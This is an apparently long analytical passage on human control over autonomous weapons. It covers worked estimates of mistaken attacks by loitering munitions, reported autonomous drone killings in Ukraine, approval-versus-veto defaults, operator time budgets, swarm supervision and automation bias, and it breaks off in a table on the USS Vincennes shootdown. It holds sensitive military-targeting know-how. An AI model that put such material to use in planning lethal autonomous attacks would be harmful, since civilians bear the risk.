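Users can also program the weapon to shut down under certain conditions, for example if it leaves the area, loses the navigation signal or has a sensor fault. The weapon has to be able to detect the condition, which is difficult when a faulty sensor gives plausible but wrong readings. A flying bomb that breaks off its attack still comes down somewhere, perhaps with a live charge, so the crew needs to know where.

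### How many mistakes to expect

An illustrative calculation shows how some of these limits combine. The numbers are invented. A weapon searches farmland for tanks, and some of the tractors and excavators there look like tanks to its sensors. For one mission:

*expected mistaken attacks = look-alikes per square kilometre × area × chance of a false match*

A weapon that searches 400 square kilometres with 0.02 look-alikes per square kilometre will encounter eight of them on average. If it has a 5 percent chance of mistaking each one for a target, it will make an average of 0.4 mistaken attacks per mission, or four in every ten missions. If the crew cuts the area to 25 square kilometres, the average falls to 0.025 with the same seeker, or one in every forty missions.

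The formula treats the area as a photograph, with nothing entering after launch. For a longer mission, the crew has to add the new arrivals:

*expected mistaken attacks = chance of a false match × (look-alikes at launch + arrivals per hour × hours)*

Suppose the large area is a square and two look-alikes drive into it every hour. The small square's boundary is a quarter as long, so with similar traffic one look-alike drives in every two hours.

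| Search area | Nothing new enters | After one hour | After six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 square kilometres | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 25 square kilometres | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.175 |

The smaller area is still much safer, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of sixteen to about six. After six hours, six out of every seven look-alikes the weapon has encountered in the small area arrived after launch. A crew that reduces the area without shortening the mission mainly excludes vehicles it could have known about before launch.

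The share of attacks that are mistaken also depends on how many real targets are present, and it can be much higher than the 5 percent chance of a false match. If the large area contains two real tanks and the weapon recognises each with 90 percent reliability, it will make 1.8 correct attacks on average alongside the 0.4 mistaken ones, so nearly one attack in five is mistaken. If the tanks have left, every attack is mistaken. The crew therefore needs good evidence that the targets are present, as well as evidence that civilians are absent.

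### Where the calculation fails

The density of look-alikes is an average, but vehicles cluster. If all eight look-alikes in the large area stand in one quarry, the expected number of mistakes in a search area of 25 square kilometres is 0.4 if it includes the quarry and zero if it doesn't. The figure of 0.025, which assumes the average density, is wrong in both cases. Errors also cluster, because a seeker that mistakes one excavator for a tank will probably make the same mistake with every excavator of that model. An army may therefore fly many missions without a mistake and then hit several civilian machines in one afternoon.

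Changed surroundings affect both of the other inputs. The density comes from an earlier survey, perhaps made before the harvest began or before families fled along the road on their tractors. The false-match rate comes from tests that may have taken place on dry ground in clear weather. A weapon that circles and examines the same tractor ten times also has ten chances to misidentify it. If the errors were independent, a 5 percent risk per look would grow to about 40 percent over ten looks.

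Deception is worse, because the enemy is trying to cause the error. A decoy wastes a munition, and if the decoy is beside a farmhouse, the munition explodes next to the farmhouse. The enemy can also disguise real tanks as farm machinery. The attacker may respond by loosening the target profile, which makes real farm machinery more likely to match.

The formula doesn't count bystanders harmed near a correctly chosen target, or people killed if the weapon crashes on the way. A crew can reasonably use it to compare two missions, but a low result doesn't show that a mission is safe.

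### The last human decision in Ukraine

When a pilot flies a drone over a working radio link, the last human decision can come an instant before impact. Jamming moves that decision earlier. Software that locks onto a target the operator has chosen can finish the attack without the link, so the last decision comes at lock-on. As of August 2026, such software was the only use of machine vision at scale in the war, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Without any link, the last decision comes at or before launch, when someone programs the route and the target profile.

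On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a 2024 drone test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, as described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. The drones had no video feed or other link. "Everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, adding that the company had not repeated the trial.

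This account of a drone test comes from one drone maker and is plausible but not established. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes. The drones sent back no video, so the number of dead must come from some other observation.

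If the account is accurate, the crew limited the area but set almost no limit on target type. Such an attack could be lawful only if everything in the area was a lawful target. Even where all the civilians have left a front line, there may be soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would forbid such an attack outright. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, renewed the call for this ban on 3 December.

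The evidence is better for the second attack, in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, though most of it comes from one side in the war. A small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, relying on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others of the same type. Meduza lists their reasons for believing that nobody was steering:

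- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones contained small Nvidia computers, which investigators believe made the targeting decisions.
- The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted. Investigators said it held terrain images for navigation, and code showing which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

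On this account, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to choose the final target. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded. Tu.no's Norwegian report *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says it hit a wall.

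Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model, which costs a few hundred dollars. This is independent evidence of the hardware, but not of what the software did. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The missing antennas and the radio silence make it likely that nobody was steering. The claim that the software was choosing its own target depends on the Ukrainian reading of the code, because the drone never reached the tanks.

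Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". But people chose the petrol station. If they meant the drone to attack only the propane tanks there, they had arguably selected a specific group of targets, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the US definition. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it found after straying off course, it was autonomous. In either case, people put civilians at risk by deciding, before launch, to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

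Further cases are likely. Ukraine said Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Ukraine's tests would fit its official position only if testing a weapon in a war zone does not count as fielding it. Outsiders will find many of these attacks hard to check because, according to Small Wars Journal, drones without communication links may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine largely intact drones only because some had failed to detonate.

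### Is programmed control human control?

A 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, which does not speak for the organisation, argued that "autonomous control is human control" because people write the software that a weapon follows. On this view, an army that uses an autonomous weapon replaces a live human decision with a decision process that people specified earlier, rather than handing the decision to a machine.

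A reader objected to the argument that programming a weapon counts as human control, because programmers can't anticipate what a machine will learn in the field. The reply was that developers would have to keep any learned behaviour within limits they had verified beforehand. A bigger problem with the argument is that people write all software, so it would count a weapon as under human control even when its operator has no idea what it will do.

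Wood avoids both problems by ruling out weapons that keep learning after launch and by requiring competent users. Wood calls a system "will-extending" if its user decides on an outcome, understands the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and sets limits that keep it close to that purpose. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon capable of doing so, each vehicle it hits is one the soldier chose to attack. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out, and argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

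On this view, a person can control a weapon and still make a mistake with it. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing knows that civilians might be inside. If civilians are inside, the soldier still controlled the grenade, though not everything that followed. Wood also objects, much as Horowitz and Scharre do to Sharkey, that a rule requiring live control of every attack would also prohibit anti-tank mines and long-range artillery.

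Many governments accept that operators can exercise some control before launch. Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025) describes a May 2025 meeting at which Germany said that people would mostly exercise control before the weapon selects a target, and Australia said that the law does not necessarily require control at the moment of selection. Russia listed limits on target types, duration, area and scale among the acceptable forms of control. France also favoured limits in time and space, but wanted operators to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during use, which requires a communications link.

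Human Rights Watch replied that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". It gave the example of proportionality, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change quickly. A commander deciding at noon can only predict whether people will walk into the street at three o'clock, and so cannot weigh the harm to them.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) applies a similar argument to Zaporizhzhia, where the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law ties guilt to intent, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that prosecutors could convict a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. That gap exists for deaths that nobody could have foreseen, but Zaporizhzhia is a poor example because it is easy to foresee that people will be near a city petrol station.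 Wood's account explains better why the operators are responsible for the deaths.

Wood's account is weaker as a theory of judgement. The soldier with the grenade judges the actual situation, whereas the operator of a weapon that searches for six hours relies on a forecast. Wood concedes that precautions must grow with the distance and delay between launch and impact, but the operator who takes them is still relying on a forecast. The reported test near Bakhmut shows another difficulty. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the drones extended their users' will almost perfectly, since the users wanted everything in the area dead and expected that result. The attack could still have been unlawful, because nobody could spare a soldier who was trying to surrender. This does not refute Wood's account, since Wood accepts that a controlled weapon can be used wrongly, but it means that control in Wood's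 sense does very little by itself to protect people in the search area.

A preset limit can replace a person's judgement as long as the facts behind that judgement stay the same. A crew can often establish that a patch of open sea will be free of other vessels for the next twenty minutes. In a market, the number of civilians changes by the minute, and neither a target profile nor a time limit longer than a few minutes can account for those changes, so someone has to watch and be able to stop the attack.

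## Approving, vetoing and stopping an attack

When conditions change too quickly for preset limits, someone has to follow the attack as it happens. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a machine runs a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. How much the supervisor can change depends on which commands the active weapon accepts and how much time there is to give them.

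### Six commands

An operator with a good video link to a loitering munition might have six commands. The operator starts the attack by sending the munition to search. If it finds three trucks, the operator can choose one or approve the one the software proposes. If the software attacks by default, the operator can veto its choice. After the munition has turned towards a truck, the operator can redirect it to another or abort the attack.

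Few weapons accept all six commands. A fire-and-forget missile usually accepts no commands after launch, and a ship's crew can stop a gun from firing but can't stop shells already in the air. Redirecting a weapon means choosing a new target, so the operator has to repeat the checks made on the first target, usually in less time.

An abort command works only if it comes early enough. Suppose an operator needs four seconds to notice a pedestrian and decide, the signal takes one second, and the munition needs two more to pull out of its dive. If the pedestrian steps into the road six seconds before impact, the abort comes a second too late. Crews therefore need to know how late they can abort and still change the result.

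Armed forces sometimes modify a weapon so that a person can approve, veto or stop its attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* describes Britain's Brimstone missile, which originally searched for its own targets after launch. That behavior was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

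### Sharkey's five levels

The usual scale for grading these arrangements comes from underwater robotics. Sound takes about two-thirds of a second to travel a kilometre through water, so a vehicle on an acoustic link has to do some things by itself between instructions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) applied a later version of the scale to air defence in *The Human Side of Automation*, for the US Army Research Laboratory. At level 1 of that version, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 10, the computer acts regardless of the operator.

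*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added that a system can have a different level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An air defence system might gather and analyse radar data without human help but fire only when an operator approves. The operator then decides whether to fire based on information that only the machine has examined.

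*Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) adapts research on supervisory control to weapons. The 2018 guidelines, which also contain the five conditions for meaningful control, assess each of five levels of supervisory control.

| Sharkey's level | Nearest levels on the ten-point scale | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
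| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses | 2 and 3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve | 4 and 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 5. A program selects and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

At level 3, the program selects a target and the operator must approve the attack. Sharkey rejects this level because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Level 4 adds time pressure, because the operator has only a limited time to veto the attack and so little chance to question the target. Even level 2, where the operator chooses from a list of targets, can fail if the program ranks the list, since a hurried operator may take the target at the top.

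The difference between levels 2 and 3 is less clear than these verdicts suggest. A level 3 analyst with an hour and independent sources to check a single proposal can deliberate, while a level 2 operator with five seconds to choose from a list of six cannot. Automation bias is a good reason to distrust quick approvals, but doesn't show that slow ones are worthless. Sharkey accepts level 2 only if the operator deliberates, and the same condition would make sense for level 3.

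### When the operator does nothing

A weapon that needs approval attacks only if an operator authorizes it, while a weapon subject to a veto attacks unless an operator stops it. The result is the same under both arrangements if the operator answers in time. But the operator may be distracted, undecided or dead, the screen may freeze, or the enemy may jam the link. Without an answer, the weapon that needs approval does not attack, while the weapon subject to a veto carries out an attack that nobody has endorsed.

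Under the law of war, the First Additional Protocol requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Sharkey objects that a veto undermines such presumptions, because the attack proceeds if the operator is still unsure when time runs out. The doctrine the Pentagon reportedly approved in April 2026 would change the default from requiring an operator's approval to letting an attack proceed unless an operator vetoes it.

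A veto does have an advantage, as an example with invented numbers shows. A warship's computer treats 100 approaching objects as threats. The crew always judges correctly when it has time, but it runs out of time for 20 of them.

| What is approaching | If the crew must approve | If the crew can only veto |
|---|---|---|
| 95 missiles and 5 airliners | 19 missiles meet no defence; the ship fires at no airliners | The ship fires at every missile and at 1 airliner |
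| 5 missiles and 95 airliners | 1 missile meets no defence; the ship fires at no airliners | The ship fires at every missile and at 19 airliners |

Nineteen missiles could easily sink the ship, so a captain under heavy attack has a strong reason to prefer a veto, but the same setting would be catastrophic in ordinary traffic. The choice of default depends on what is likely to be in the air, which the captain has to judge before any particular object appears.

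### A time budget

The crew runs out of time because of the speed of the incoming object and the distance at which the radar detects it. The following budget is also illustrative. A radar detects an object 40 kilometres away, closing at 800 metres per second:

*40,000 metres ÷ 800 metres per second = 50 seconds until it arrives*

The system needs 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, by which time the object is 32 kilometres away. The interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach its target, so the crew must launch before the object comes within 12 kilometres. That leaves the crew 25 seconds to identify the object, check that no friendly or civilian aircraft could explain the track, get permission if the rules of engagement require it, and decide whether to launch.

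If a second object arrives at the same time as the first, the officer still has only 25 seconds for both decisions. An officer who needs 20 seconds for each will finish the first with five seconds to spare and the second 15 seconds too late. The officer could make both decisions in time only if the radar detected the second object at least 15 seconds after the first. If the battery needs approval to fire, it won't fire at the second object in time, and if it fires unless vetoed, it will fire before the officer has finished checking what the object is.

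| Incoming objects | Time until arrival | Time to decide, after tracking and flight | Time per object for one officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, from 40 km at 800 m/s | 50 s | 25 s | 25 s |
| Two together | 50 s | 25 s | 12.5 s |
| Ten together | 50 s | 25 s | 2.5 s |
| One, from 20 km at 800 m/s | 25 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| One slow drone, from 5 km at 50 m/s | 100 s | 75 s | 75 s |
| Thirty slow drones together | 100 s | 75 s | 2.5 s |

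A lone officer has too little time to assess either the ten missiles or the single missile detected at 20 kilometres, but adding officers would help only against the ten. Five officers would have 12.5 seconds per object, provided they can divide the work and each has authority to decide. Against the single missile, only earlier detection, faster tracking or a faster interceptor would give officers any time to decide, with each extra 800 metres of detection range adding one second.

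### How many machines can one person supervise?

Attention is also the limit when the machines belong to the operator's own side. Two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, expressed it this way:

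*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to full performance. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to while ignoring the first, and the 1 is added to count that first robot. Olsen and Goodrich's original version adds the two quantities and divides by the interaction effort, which gives the same result.

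Suppose a search drone can fly for 120 seconds without attention and each check takes 30 seconds. The operator can check four other drones before returning to the first, so the fan-out is five. If each check also involves judging a possible target, which takes another 90 seconds, the interaction time rises to 120 seconds and the fan-out drops to two. If the operator spends only 10 seconds on the judgement, the fan-out rises to four. An army can therefore increase the number of drones per operator by giving operators less time to judge each target.

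Crandall and colleagues call the result an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. Operators also lose time when they switch between robots, because they have to find out what the next robot has been doing while its performance continues to fall. According to Olsen and Goodrich, every extra robot gives the operator more to remember, which makes each interaction harder. They also note that an engineer can lengthen the neglect time simply by slowing the robot down. Later experiments by Olsen and Wood supported the basic equation.

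The choice of threshold matters most with weapons. A drone can search a valley efficiently for an hour and still pick the wrong vehicle in the first minute, so a neglect time based on search performance is a poor guide to how long the drone can safely choose targets alone. Fan-out also assumes that the operator can attend to the drones in turn. Five drones that reach the same enemy column may all need a decision at once, which gives the operator the same problem as the officer facing several missiles.

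### One supervisor and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested much larger groups in its OFFSET programme, which sent swarms of small ground robots and drones into mock towns on US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They measured the workload of their team's two swarm commanders, who worked in separate shifts, during the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. An algorithm combined measurements of the commanders' mental, physical, speech and listening workload with estimates of their visual workload. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, and the commanders completed their missions.

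A commander wearing a virtual reality headset gave orders to groups of robots instead of steering a hundred machines individually. An order might be to survey the outside of a building, and software could choose which robots to send. Robots with low batteries could arrange their own replacements. Much of the mission followed a plan that the team had prepared and tested in simulation. An operator who commands ten groups of ten robots needs a fan-out closer to ten than to a hundred.

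The exercise also did not test target identification, the hardest part of supervising an armed swarm. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians and explosives. The robots' cameras could read the tags easily, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a garden tool. The results are good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm through a planned search, but they provide very little evidence about whether that person could judge its attacks.

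Although the average workload was low, Adams and colleagues report that the commanders frequently crossed the overload threshold, and Adams said in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that they did so for a few minutes at a time. If an attack had to be vetoed within 25 seconds, a commander could be overloaded for that entire period. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the human work differently, into five roles. These included a commander who planned the mission without directly controlling the swarm, an operator, and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. Whether one person can run a swarm therefore depends partly on which of these roles are counted as running it.

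Sudden changes in the number of drones make a swarm harder to monitor. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and tried to report the colour of one that disappeared. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, they were less accurate than when it stayed the same, and some described stress or panic. Small reductions brought relief, but volunteers still rated their workload higher than when the number didn't change. They were not trained operators and chose no targets, so the experiment can't establish how many drones a weapon crew can safely monitor. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one number for all swarms. But a crew that copes well with a steady four tracks may do worse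 if the number suddenly rises to twelve.

### What the display must show

To veto an attack sensibly, an operator needs a reason to think the machine is wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini require the design to give operators information about the machine's data in a form they can understand, and an explanation of why the machine proposes an action or is about to take it.

A label such as "hostile, 94 percent" meets neither requirement, because the operator has nothing to compare it with. For an approaching aircraft, a useful display would show its speed, height and course, which sensors detected it and how recently, and whether it is following an airline route. It would also show what the computer could not establish, such as whether the aircraft is sending an identification signal. For a ground target, the operator needs a live picture of the surroundings as well as the target, since the software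 may have identified a truck correctly but missed the people beside it.

The operator must also know what the weapon will do next. Hawley and colleagues use a standard definition of situation awareness, which includes perceiving and understanding events and projecting how they will develop. The display should therefore show how many seconds remain for a veto, what will happen if nobody responds and, after a veto, whether the weapon has received it. Without that confirmation, an operator whose link has failed may believe the attack is over.

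All this information takes time to read. For sudden or massed attacks, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest using colours to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. An operator can take in a colour in a second or two, but the colour shows how confident the computer is and gives the operator no independent way to check whether the computer is right. A crew with 2.5 seconds per object can do little more with such a display than notice an object whose colour differs from the rest.

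### The case of the missile salvo

Taken literally, Sharkey's verdicts would forbid a ship's crew from letting its guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. The military replies that the crew would then die. Hawley and colleagues argue that missiles now arrive so fast, and air defence has become so complex, that every approach worth considering involves automation. They note that Patriot batteries successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in automatic mode, with operators monitoring, though the batteries also fired on friendly forces.

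Amoroso and Tamburrini belong to the committee that Sharkey chairs, but they accept part of this reply. They would make levels 1 and 2 the rule and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, though they would still rule out level 5. Approval would be enough for targets that people had already selected during planning, or in places such as the high seas and deserts where there are no civilians. A veto would be enough only for purely defensive systems that protect people from incoming shells and missiles, such as the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would count in favour of stricter control because they make a weapon less predictable.

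The time budget supports an exception for missile defence, but it also shows a problem with how Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it. When the radar detects a missile at 20 kilometres, nobody has time to veto the first shot. The system is nominally level 4 because it has a veto button, but for that shot it works at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow. They also allow that level 5 could be compatible with human control if the limits on area and time are so tight that every targeting decision traces back to a person. A captain who switches the guns to automatic for ten minutes over an empty sea comes close to meeting that test, and those limits justify the practice better than a veto that nobody has time to use.

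The argument that salvos arrive too fast for human approval is much weaker outside missile defence. A loitering munition over a town can usually keep circling while its operator takes another minute to identify a vehicle. Thirty slow drones approaching a base do create a deadline, but an army can give its operators more time for each decision by detecting the drones earlier and assigning more operators. An army that chose not to pay for these measures can't fairly claim that approval was physically impossible.

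Even a ship under missile attack can use different defaults for different objects on its radar. In the illustrative budget, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second would take 160 seconds to cover the 40 kilometres, leaving 135 seconds to decide. The crew could let the guns fire automatically at objects too fast for anyone to assess and require approval for everything slower. This would protect most airliners, as long as the computer measures their speed correctly and the officers use that time to check what each object is.

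## Automatic and controlled thinking in the operator

An officer who gains a few extra seconds to check an approaching aircraft may use them to confirm a first impression. Many psychologists distinguish automatic from controlled processing. Familiar cues trigger automatic processing, which is fast, practised and almost effortless. Controlled processing is slow and takes attention, and people use it to weigh alternatives. Sharkey's argument against quick approvals and vetoes depends on this distinction, which owes much to experiments with letters and digits.

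### The search experiments of 1977

The American psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published the experiments in two papers. The second, Shiffrin and Schneider's *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (1977), reviews the first paper's results and adds new ones.

At the start of each trial, a volunteer memorised one to four characters. A screen then showed 20 frames in quick succession, each with one to four characters, and the volunteer had to respond if a memorised character appeared. The psychologists defined the "load" as the number of memorised characters multiplied by the number in each frame. A volunteer looking for any of four characters in frames of two had a load of eight, because checking one frame could take eight comparisons.

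The crucial variable was whether characters kept the same role from trial to trial. They did under consistent mapping, where a volunteer might always look for digits among consonants. Under varied mapping, the letter K could be a target in one trial and a distractor in the next.

With varied mapping, volunteers missed more targets as the load rose, but with consistent mapping the load made almost no difference. The hardest version with consistent mapping was easier than the easiest with varied mapping. At a load of eight, volunteers with consistent mapping detected about 92 percent of targets, although each frame lasted only 120 milliseconds.

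In a follow-up, four new volunteers searched for letters from one half of the alphabet among letters from the other half, again at a load of eight. At 200 milliseconds per frame, they at first detected just over half the targets. After 1,500 trials they detected about 90 percent, and their false alarms had fallen from about 12 percent to 3 percent. When the frames sped up to 120 milliseconds, they still detected about 82 percent. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that a controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per frame to do as well, at least five times as long.

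The experimenters then told the volunteers that the targets and distractors had switched places. Their hit rate fell below that of beginners. They needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90 percent, compared with about 900 the first time, so knowing about the switch was not enough to stop them from responding as they had been trained.

These results come from a few people doing a very simple task. If they also hold for weapon crews, the response to an alarm tone that always means an incoming missile can become automatic. Judging a radar track heading for the ship would stay slow and get harder with every additional track, because such a track is sometimes a fighter and sometimes an airliner. A crew that has trained for months against one enemy's signals may also keep reacting to them after an ally starts using the same equipment.

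### From detecting letters to judging targets

Later writers extended the distinction from noticing to reasoning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote of an automatic System 1 and a controlled System 2. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. A quick check shows that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities got this wrong, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones.

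This automatic thinking differs from the kind in the search experiments. Shiffrin and Schneider's volunteers developed their fast responses over hundreds of trials, with a tone after every mistake, whereas the answer "10 cents" comes to mind without any practice.

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who had both developed theories of this type, argued in 2013 that the two kinds of thinking usually differ in speed and effort but are not defined by them. They defined controlled thinking as the kind that needs working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information. Controlled thinking lets people imagine a situation other than the one they believe they are in, as when an operator asks, "What would I be seeing if this were an airliner?" An operator who is also tracking five other aircraft has little working memory left for that question.

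Some psychologists doubt that there are two systems. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that properties such as "fast", "unconscious" and "effortless" do not reliably occur together. A skilled driver, for example, steers with little effort but on purpose, and can stop at will. Later experimenters found that under consistent mapping, load could stop affecting performance even without long practice, so practice may not fully explain the 1977 results.

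If the critics are right, it is a mistake to ask which system an operator was using, but it still makes sense to ask how much practice the operator had with that kind of judgement and what else needed attention at the time. Deliberation does not guarantee a good answer either. Kahneman and Klein cite Evans's view that people using controlled thinking tend to settle for a satisfactory answer without considering alternatives.

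### Four liabilities at a weapon console

In the 2018 guidelines, Sharkey argues that automatic reasoning is dangerous for supervising weapons because of four properties, which he takes from Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

Automatic reasoning neglects ambiguity and suppresses doubt. Suppose a thermal camera shows a truck with a long tube on its back, which could be a rocket launcher or an irrigation pipe. An operator who has spent the week looking for launchers sees a launcher and feels no doubt, because the possibility of a pipe never comes to mind.

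People thinking automatically also invent causes and intentions. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees people loading rakes onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles. Later events then seem to fit that mistake. The observer assumes the truck is escaping if it drives off quickly, or that a house is a weapons store if the truck stops there.

Automatic reasoning also favours belief over doubt. When a computer proposes a target, an operator who relies on automatic reasoning alone is very likely to accept it and then notice whatever supports it. Sharkey explains automation bias this way, and experimenters have measured the bias directly.

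The last liability is a tendency to build a story from the evidence at hand and ignore what is missing. Sharkey describes a man who looks hostile because he is firing a rifle, but the wider scene would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. A drone's camera makes this mistake easier to make, because zooming in on the man may leave the goats out of the frame.

People can also treat missing evidence as confirmation of what they already believe. *Fratricide* (Rafferty, Stanton and Walker, 2009) analyses a case from April 1994, when two American F-15 pilots were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. No aircraft were supposed to enter the zone before the fighters had swept it. When the pilots detected two helicopters, controllers in a radar aircraft reported no contacts there, and the helicopters did not answer an electronic identification query. The pilots flew past to look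 and mistook the helicopters, which were US Army Black Hawks with extra fuel tanks, for Iraqi ones. They shot both down, killing 26 people. Neither the controllers' lack of contacts nor the unanswered query ruled out friendly helicopters, but both strengthened the pilots' belief that no friendly aircraft were in the area.

Sharkey's list explains how a competent person can make such a mistake, but it doesn't show how often weapon crews do. It also describes how people reason automatically when they lack the relevant skill. Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying how professionals who have that skill make decisions under pressure.

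### The case for trained recognition

In 1986 Klein and two colleagues reported on how commanders of firefighting companies choose what to do at a fire. Most commanders considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised the type of fire from more than a decade of experience, and a plausible action came to mind. The commander imagined carrying it out, gave the order if it seemed likely to work, and otherwise adjusted the plan or moved on to the next idea. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

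Klein's model combines automatic and controlled thinking. Recognizing a situation automatically brings an option to mind, which the commander then deliberately tests by imagining how it would play out. Researchers have since found the same pattern among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations. If Klein is right, requiring an experienced operator to list and compare alternatives could waste time without improving the decision. But the operator still needs enough time to test the option, which an officer with 2.5 seconds per missile does not have.

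Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had spent much of his promoting its use, so they expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the surroundings are regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns, for example, can sometimes detect a serious infection before blood tests do, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right.

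When these conditions are absent, people still have intuitions, but they can't tell good ones from bad by how they feel. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on its quality. Several weak reports that repeat one another can therefore make a crew very sure of something false.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments. The findings of all three are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

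The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. In late June, Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by airliners. American commanders had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. That morning, Vincennes and another ship were firing at Iranian gunboats, after boats in the area had fired on the cruiser's helicopter.

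The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its sensor data, so investigators could compare it with what the crew reported. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Iranian time | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
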